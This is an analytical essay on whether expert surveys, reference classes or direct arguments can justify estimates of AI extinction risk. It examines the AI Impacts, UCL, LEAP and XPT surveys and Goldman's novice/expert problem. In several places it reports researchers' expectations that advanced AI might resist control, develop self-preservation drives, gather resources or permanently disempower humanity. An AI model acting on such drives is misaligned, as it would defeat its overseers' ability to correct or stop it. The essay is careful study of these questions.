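# Expert consensus, the outside view and direct argument as grounds for confidence about AI extinction risk

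## What would justify confidence about AI extinction risk?

Extinction risk from AI is the probability that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. People who work on AI often give a single estimate of it, called p(doom), and their estimates range from zero to nearly 100%. No such event has happened, so nobody can calculate the probability from past frequencies. People instead base their estimates on what experts believe, how comparable cases turned out, or arguments about AI systems themselves. There is disagreement about how much confidence any of these can justify.

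The dispute reached the general public in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also considered current risks low. Two days later Fortune (2026) put the views of Coxon's post at over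 150 million.

Many critics objected more to the number than to the warning. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that outsiders who hear "10%" from an alignment lead assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID could at least compare it with earlier outbreaks. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but conceded that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

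The complaint is fair, but the lack of data behind Hubinger's 10% estimate doesn't mean it is too high. Someone who prefers 0.1% has no recorded extinctions to base that estimate on either.

### What the number means

Hubinger's figure must be a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because the next decade will happen only once. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently proposed this reading of probability in the 1920s, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* recounts. The classic way to make it exact is with a bet. Your degree of belief in an event is *p* if *p* is the price at which you would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If your degree of belief is 10%, a ticket that pays £1 is worth 10 pence to you.

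Bets are a poor way to measure someone's confidence that humanity will go extinct, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* reports that a man in Britain placed such a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. Comparing extinction with a random draw avoids this problem. Someone who gives extinction a 10% probability considers it exactly as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

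Degrees of belief must be coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Suppose a person gives 6% to extinction by AI that has escaped human control, 6% to extinction by people misusing AI, and only 10% to "one or the other", treating the two as exclusive. A bettor sells this person a £1 ticket on each outcome for 6p and buys a £1 ticket on "one or the other" from them for 10p. The payouts cancel, so the person loses 2p whatever happens.

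But coherence is a weak demand, since a p(doom) of 95% and one of 0.1% can both be coherent. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), makes this its main objection: no outcome short of the catastrophe could show that a stated 30% was mistaken, so the figure describes the speaker and tells us nothing about the world. That seems too strong. A degree of belief is supposed to change with evidence by a definite rule (on learning *E*, your new probability for *X* becomes your old probability for *X* given *E*), so a person at 10% ought to be able to name findings that would take them to 3% or to 30%, and other people can check whether those findings arrive. It is harder to answer the essay's further point that no tested model connects findings like the failure rate of an alignment technique to the chance that everyone dies.

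### Which outcome, and by when

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, joined the exchange by warning of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes are similarly bad.

Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction, because it also includes a permanent loss of human control or potential that leaves people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a definition based on mass death instead. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, a catastrophe is the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. A plague that killed 15% of humanity would be mass death, but not an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A permanent AI takeover that killed no one would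 be an existential catastrophe without mass death.

Writers often shift between expert consensus, the outside view and direct argument, and the figures below look alike. They come from posts and interviews collected by Axios, including its *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*; *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues; and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

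| Who | Figure | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date |
| "Concerned" experts in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues | 20% | existential catastrophe | 2100 |
| Median LEAP expert, if AI progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | 10% | AI-related deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 |

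An estimate can depend more on the outcome and conditions specified than on who is asked. The same LEAP experts gave 2% instead of 10% if AI progress is slow, and they gave 62% for a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Even careful writers can confuse one outcome with another. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, introduces a 25% estimate as one of existential catastrophe and a few pages later calls it an estimate of extinction. Dates get confused too. Shendruk attached Hubinger's 10% to 2030, but Hubinger wrote of the next ten years, and it was Coxon who wrote of the end of this decade. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) guarded against some of this confusion by asking about extinction and catastrophe in separate questions, as Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts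 think about existential risks*.

### Three people who say 5%

Suppose three people each put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 5%.

Ruth has read a survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5%. Omar has collected twenty cases in which a far more capable group or species met a weaker one. The weaker side died out in one of them. Ines has multiplied the probabilities of four premises. She gives 80% to AI surpassing people at every kind of planning this century, 25% to such an AI having aims its makers did not intend, 50% to that AI then taking control, and 50% to everyone dying as a result. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the result is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%.

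Ruth relies on expert testimony. Philosophers say you treat someone as an expert about an event if your probability for it, given that the expert's probability is *x*, is also *x*. Most people treat a weather forecaster this way about tomorrow's rain, and they have good reason to, because the forecasts are tested against the weather every day. Ruth has to defend treating AI researchers the same way about extinction. She also has to show that the researchers answered the question she is asking, that those who replied resemble those who did not, and that they did not simply take their estimates from each other.

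Ruth also has a deeper difficulty. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) distinguish inductive estimates, which start from past cases, deductive estimates, which start from a theory, and subjective estimates, which rest on a forecaster's judgment. They argue that a subjective estimate still needs an inductive or deductive basis, even though the forecaster doesn't have to explain it. If they are right, Ruth's 5% is just a widely shared guess unless the survey answers ultimately rest on reasoning like Omar's or Ines's.

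Omar takes what forecasters call the outside view, which means he estimates an outcome from how often it occurred in similar past cases. The set of cases is his reference class, and one in twenty is its base rate. His arithmetic is correct, but his estimate depends on which cases count as similar. He could instead have chosen every new technology since the plough, a class that contains no extinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor examine several proposed classes, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and conclude that none is informative about building superintelligent AI or losing control of it. They concede that no reference class is uniquely correct, even in car insurance, and that the difference between car insurance and AI risk is one of degree. That leaves room for Omar's approach, but he has to show that his cases are similar enough to AI to support a numerical estimate.

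Ines takes the inside view, reasoning from the particular features of the case. Her argument is object-level because it concerns AI and society and doesn't appeal to who believes what. She must defend all four figures, and small errors in them compound. Raising each figure by a quarter would increase her 5% to 12%, and lowering each by a quarter would reduce it to 1.6%. She must also explain why extinction could happen only through these four steps, since any other way it could happen would add to the total.

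Ruth, Omar and Ines all estimate the risk at 5%, but new evidence would affect their estimates differently. If the survey's respondents had misread the question, Ruth's estimate would lose its support, while Omar and Ines could keep theirs. If someone found a reliable way to give advanced AI the intended aims, Ines's second premise would become less probable, but Omar's twenty cases would not change.

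Few people rely on only one of these grounds. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes how the mathematician Timothy Gowers came to take the question seriously. He was more worried about climate change than about AI, but he knew that many intelligent people disagreed and had thought about it more than he had, so he agreed to advise a new institute on AI safety and began reading the arguments. Their views persuaded him that the question deserved his time, but he did not let them settle his answer, and he says he is still far too uncertain to press a position on anyone.

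### How high, and how firm

Two estimates can give the same probability but differ in firmness, which is how well they hold up against new evidence. For example, two engineers might each give a pump a 5% chance of failing this year, one after seeing 1 failure in 20 pumps and the other after seeing 50 in 1,000. If each then sees one more pump fail, the first engineer's estimate rises to 2 in 21, or about 9.5%, and the second's rises to 51 in 1,001, or about 5.1%.

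Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes recording the difference for AI by having experts split their confidence into three parts that sum to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The splits (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) both yield a probability of 25%, because in each the first part is a quarter of the first two combined. The first expert claims to know a good deal, while the second has so little evidence that a modest discovery could change the estimate drastically. Axios similarly observed of the September dispute that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty" inside a lab, while the public hears it as it would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. Hubinger's estimate may well be high and still easily changed by new evidence.

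Low estimates of extinction risk need the same justification as high ones. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in the newsletter Interconnects that he considers the chance of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing". He expects AI to speed up its own development less than people in the labs believe, chiefly because current models are very uneven in their abilities and human organisations remain a bottleneck. These are reasons to think that one route to catastrophe, runaway self-improvement, is slower or less likely. Lambert does not supply the further premises needed to show that the overall risk of extinction is too low to discuss.

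A very low probability of extinction needs strong justification. For Ines's four-step argument to yield one in a million, her premises would have to average about 3% each, or one of them would have to be close to impossible, and somebody would have to show why. A sceptic can instead rely on testimony, such as the 0.38% that the median superforecaster in the XPT gave for extinction by 2100, but then faces the same problems as Ruth. Shendruk's remark that religions have been predicting the end for thousands of years, and have been wrong every time, appeals to a base rate, so it needs Omar's defence of similarity. The appeal is also weak because, as Shendruk partly notes, nobody would be here to record it if one of the predictions had come true.

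The investor Marc Andreessen takes the extreme position that his p(doom) is 0%, which the Cosmos Institute calls a logical impossibility. An estimate of zero is strictly coherent, but Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so a person who means it literally has decided in advance that no evidence will change their estimate. Refusing to give any number, as Gold recommends, differs from giving a low one because it leaves open how large the risk is.

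### Track records in a young field

People usually decide whose probabilities to trust by looking at how their earlier ones turned out. Ramsey gave the example of a person who sees a yellow toadstool and wonders whether it is unwholesome. He answered that the best degree of belief is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. A forecaster whose probabilities match frequencies in this way is well calibrated, so things given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time.

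A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can forecast a 30% chance of rain every day and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone predict which days will be wet. Scoring rules therefore also reward forecasts that distinguish wet days from dry ones. Two scoring rules are standard, and in the versions used here a lower score is better.

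- The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event fails to happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens.
- The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually occurred. The same forecast scores −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 if the event fails to happen and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 if it happens. A forecast of zero for something that then happens earns an infinite penalty.

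Under either rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating their honest belief. Superforecasters, a term from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, are generalists who have earned very good scores, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within months or a few years. Domain experts have professional knowledge of AI or AI safety, but may never have had a forecast scored. A person can have either qualification without the other, and scores of this kind are weak evidence of skill at judging very rare events.

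The study of AI extinction risk is young in the sense that it has no past case to learn from, no settled theory of how capability, control and harm scale together, and few resolved forecasts about harm. Nobody has seen a civilisation-ending asteroid impact either, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the probability of a global catastrophe from asteroids can be credibly estimated. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's energy to its frequency and damage, so they can extrapolate to sizes they have never seen. Some resolved forecasts about AI harm are on the way. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives, events small enough for people to observe and learn from.

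The record on capabilities is longer, and it favours the people now warning about extinction. Lambert grants that many insiders bet early on AI's progress and have been right about it "again and again", doing better than he would have. He denies that this makes them right about what comes next. A record of predicting what AI can do is much stronger evidence about the first of Ines's four premises than about the other three.

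## Do AI researchers agree about the risk?

Ruth's 5% matches the best-known survey result in this debate. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. It offered these roughly 20,000 people $50 each to take part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 did, or 15% of those contacted. No earlier survey of AI researchers had been so large. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies to its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

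### What AI Impacts asked in 2023

Nearly every respondent estimated the probability of the worst outcomes twice. The first time, they had to assume that somebody will eventually build "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At the end of the survey, each answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The three questions differed only in the cause they named and whether they set a deadline.

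| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

None of the survey's four questions was about extinction alone. A respondent who expected AI to rule over people forever, with everyone still alive, would have counted that outcome too. Even so, the headlines in January 2024 were that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind, since some wrote in other disasters when given the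 chance. The survey doesn't give the probability of extinction by 2100, which is the figure Ruth wanted.

The third row of the table gives a median of 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI, twice the 5% median for extinction caused by AI advances in general. Loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. But different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the two groups gave similar answers. The share giving at least 10% was 51% for loss of control and 47% for AI advances in general, a difference that chance could produce. Because people answer in round numbers, that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

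The mean answer to the general question was 9%, well above the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high numbers. In a smaller version of the survey in 2022, the mean was 14%. Average concern about the worst outcomes therefore fell by 2023, even though researchers expected HLMI sooner, giving it a 50% chance by 2047 rather than 2060. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

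About 68% of these people thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### Why only 3% named existential risk

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think that asking researchers for probabilities was a mistake because it treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. In June and July 2024, their team at University College London emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had written AI preprints and received 4,260 usable responses. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

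The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4%. Karanam, a member of the team, summarised the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

That goes too far, because the question was about each person's greatest worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% probability may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts' own respondents showed this pattern when Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme", while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked only seventh for extreme concern. So the same group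 gave a 5% median for extinction and ranked its worries in roughly the order that the London team found a year later.

Some related fears were counted separately in the London categories. "Alignment and control" got 4.0%, and advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment each got less. Adding these four to the 3% gives at most 12%, so the great majority of researchers, when free to name anything, named something else. AI Impacts' figures don't contradict this, and it is a mistake to read the 5% median as a sign that the field is preoccupied with extinction.

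### Objections to the 2023 survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he noted that not every researcher accepts the assumption that HLMI will be built. The three later questions did not include that assumption and their medians were no lower, which weakens this objection. But respondents had already given a probability for "extremely bad" outcomes earlier in the same survey, and some may have repeated it. Similar results from four wordings are therefore weaker evidence than similar results from four separate surveys would be.

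Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. He is right about the wording, so two respondents who both wrote 5% may have been thinking of different events.

There is also direct evidence that these researchers' forecasts depend on how a question is worded. AI Impacts asked half of them how likely HLMI was by certain years, and the other half when its probability would reach certain levels. The first group gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 34 years, and the second group within 17. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues report these results themselves and accept that they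 count against the accuracy of the forecasts.

Another worry is that the 85% who didn't answer may differ from those who did. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she does most requests for work from strangers. She suspected that the people who reply are more junior, but seniority made little difference to the answers. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. That objection is fair, and a high response rate among the people invited would not have fixed the omission.

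AI Impacts has several replies to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to answer. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have left on reaching the questions about extinction. The most useful reply is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. These respondents seem unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause.

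This shows that committed campaigners did not create the 5%, but not that the median for the whole field is 5%. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If only 48% of the people who never replied would have done the same, the share across everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48% = 49.5%, and the median would fall below 5%. A ten-point gap between people who answer surveys and people who don't is plausible. Even then, about half of the field would give at least 5%, so it would still be true that many AI researchers see a real chance of disaster.

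The same objection applies more strongly to the London survey. O’Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of the people they invited. They did not pay participants, and they acknowledge that some self-selection is likely.

Critics have also pointed out that funders connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk, paid for part of AI Impacts' work. Grace answers that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The published data and questions are a better safeguard than her assurance, since anyone can check them.

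Finally, people may write "5%" when they only mean "very unlikely". Karger and colleagues, who ran the XPT, found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI could differ by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they asked. The low answers came from people who had first seen the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that a person whose real estimate is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. Both replies are reasonable, but nobody seems to have tried giving AI researchers the same rare-event odds and "1 in X" format, so it is hard to know how firmly they hold their 5%.

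More careful surveys are possible. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. AI Impacts' survey took about 15 minutes. Extra time makes careless mistakes less likely, though it doesn't ensure that forecasts about the year 2100 are right.

### Who gets asked

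In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, asked people who were about to attend, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The median was 25% and the mean 34%.

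This is five times the median that AI Impacts found, and the choice of people probably explains most of the difference, since people who consider a risk negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. The organisers acknowledge this, and one commenter complained that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The question also doesn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

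The effect of self-selection is easier to see when surveys ask much the same question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters who were mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Three-quarters of them put the chance of HLMI leading to "extremely bad" outcomes like human extinction above 10%. Among AI Impacts' respondents, 38% put it at 10% or more.

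This comparison doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. People who work on AI safety may be more worried because they know the arguments better, or they may have learned the arguments because they were already worried. The comparison does show that the 25% shouldn't be quoted as the opinion of "AI experts" in general. Polling a meeting of people who had publicly dismissed the risk would give a very low median, which wouldn't represent AI experts in general either.

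The respondents at the summit were a selected group, but they disagreed too. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

### What divides researchers

Much of the disagreement about risk seems to follow from disagreement about what AI will become. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at a leading conference, and got 111 responses. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch off any that misbehave, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge by themselves.

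Field also tested how well respondents knew the basic ideas of AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue them by the same means, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of the idea, which doesn't match the paper's table. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with these ideas, and Field concludes that explaining them better is the place to start.

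The causation could run the other way, because people who find a danger implausible rarely read up on it. The sample also included only ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship with which Field was affiliated. And AI Impacts' result for people who had hardly thought about the subject suggests that unfamiliarity alone doesn't lead to very low estimates. Still, if most machine-learning researchers have never studied the main argument for the risk, their doubts about it and their 5% estimate are weaker evidence than their professional standing would suggest.

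The London survey shows a similar split. About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The latter group was five times as likely to name hype.

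*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers about the prospect of AI systems that build better AI systems. The interviews showed a divide between AI companies and academia. Field writes that researchers at the top companies worry most about automating their own job. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure how wide the divide is, but it matters for interpreting the surveys, because most of their respondents are academics. In the London sample 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and in Field's survey two-thirds were academics. Employees of AI companies know more about the newest systems, but they also have careers and often money at stake, which could bias them in either direction.

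The clearest evidence that expectations about progress drive estimates of risk comes from LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to estimate the chance of AI causing mass death, which LEAP defines as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

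| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two researchers who agree about how dangerous a given level of AI would be could still report very different risks if they expect different rates of progress. But the experts also disagreed about the danger itself. In their written explanations, some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and others did not.

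These figures are for mass death, so a coherent forecaster can't give a higher probability that AI kills everyone within five years. The figures can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 5%, which also covers permanent disempowerment.

Combining the two rows into one overall estimate would require the probability of each world. LEAP's 23% figure for rapid progress by 2030 is the experts' estimate of what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario came closest to reality, not the probability of that scenario. An early report made it seem like a probability, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after critics noticed, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

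Experts don't agree about smaller disasters either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the implied chance is lower. But the median LEAP expert gave only a 62% chance, by 2050, to an event that could be as small as 50 deaths.

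### What most researchers accept

AI researchers do not agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Median estimates for the period to 2100 or beyond range from 2% to 25%, depending on the group, the outcome and the assumptions, and answers within each group vary much more widely. Field cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

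There is much more support for the claim that the risk is too large to dismiss. In both 2022 and 2023, a majority of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of extinction or a comparable outcome at 5% or more, whichever question they answered. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the risk is 3% and hears others say 25% could reasonably hold both views.

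The support has limits. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers by Michael and colleagues, in which only 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey drew only 327 responses from a target population of 6,323 and predates the advances of the following years, but most respondents did not accept even that such a catastrophe was plausible. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which found a median probability of 2% for "extremely bad" outcomes. That is lower than 5%, but not negligible for an event of that size.

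Public statements are a different kind of evidence, because they record who agreed but not who declined to sign. In May 2023 many of the best-known people in AI signed a sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%, which helps to explain how it attracted so many names. The signatures do show that people within the field, and not only outsiders, take extinction seriously.

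*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI progress will outrun our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress. The signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. People could sign it while disagreeing about whether anyone should use those tools to slow down yet.

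AI researchers agree much more about prioritizing safety research than about slowing AI progress. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose something slower than the current speed and 39% chose something faster.

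Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 7, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Comparing this with the 35% of 2023 does not establish a trend, because the new figure concerns the most advanced systems rather than AI progress as a whole, and a different sample could account for much of the change. Favouring a slowdown also does not imply a high estimate of extinction risk, since a researcher might want one because of jobs, cyberattacks or the concentration of power.

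## When does agreement among experts count as evidence?

Even if all 2,778 researchers in AI Impacts' survey had answered 5%, Ruth would still need a reason to think 5% was right. Experts can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth. In 1956 leading American geneticists drafted a consensus report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves, and they thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty.

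Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, discusses this case while asking when a lay person may infer that a claim is true from the fact that experts agree on it. His answer is that shared knowledge has to be the best explanation of the agreement, better than luck, a common bias or a wish to present a united front. He thinks it probably is when three conditions hold together:

- The experts mean the same thing by the claim and apply the same standards of evidence.
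- Several kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- The people who agree differ in their backgrounds and interests.

Estimates of AI extinction risk fail the test of shared meaning, because AI Impacts' questions covered more than extinction and each respondent had to decide what would count. Miller compares agreement without shared meaning to the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, where delegates could sign one document because terms such as "family planning" stayed open to interpretation. He also shares the philosopher Steve Fuller's view that agreement found by polling people is usually accidental, since each person answers separately and for their own reasons, and a different wording might have produced a different result. The 5% is the median of answers that ran from 0% to 100%, so it doesn't show even an accidental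 consensus.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Ruth is therefore in the position of the novice in *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), who hears experts contradict each other and can't settle the matter from her own knowledge. Goldman lists five things she could look at: each side's arguments, how many other experts agree with it, its credentials, its interests and biases, and its track record.

Novices usually can't check large parts of an expert's argument, but Goldman thinks they can still learn something by watching experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more, although a smooth debater can give the same impression without the knowledge. This test doesn't help much with AI extinction, because both sides have replies to nearly everything. It does help that the argument is less technical than most. Novices can think about whether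 a system that had taken control would have any reason to kill everyone, even though they can't judge a claim about how training shapes a neural network.

Credentials help less than they seem to, because a doctorate or prize in machine learning shows only that other specialists think a person has mastered machine learning, and no institution certifies knowledge of how civilisations end.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001 hardly anyone could check a forecast of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. Someone whose forecasts of this kind keep proving right must know something that others don't. Forecasts of extinction never become checkable in this way, because humanity's survival to 2100 would be compatible with a risk of 5%, 25% or even 50%. Even forecasting when human-level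 AI will arrive suffers from a lack of resolved forecasts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should give up on finding a method for novices to judge experts. That may be too pessimistic in general, since a patient can find out which of two surgeons has the better results. It is closer to the truth for AI extinction, where Ruth can examine only how many experts agree and what interests they have.

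### How many opinions are there?

A guru with a thousand obedient followers has a thousand people agreeing with him, and their agreement is worth nothing beyond his own opinion. Goldman gives the exact condition. Suppose expert X believes a claim H and expert Y does too. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

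For example, suppose Ruth thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and X accepts such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 40% of the time when they are false. X is twice as likely to accept the claim if it is true, so learning that X accepts it should move Ruth's odds from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%. If Y is equally reliable and investigated separately, Y's agreement doubles the odds again, to 4:1, or 80%. If Y copies X, Ruth should stay at 67%. She should also stay there if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

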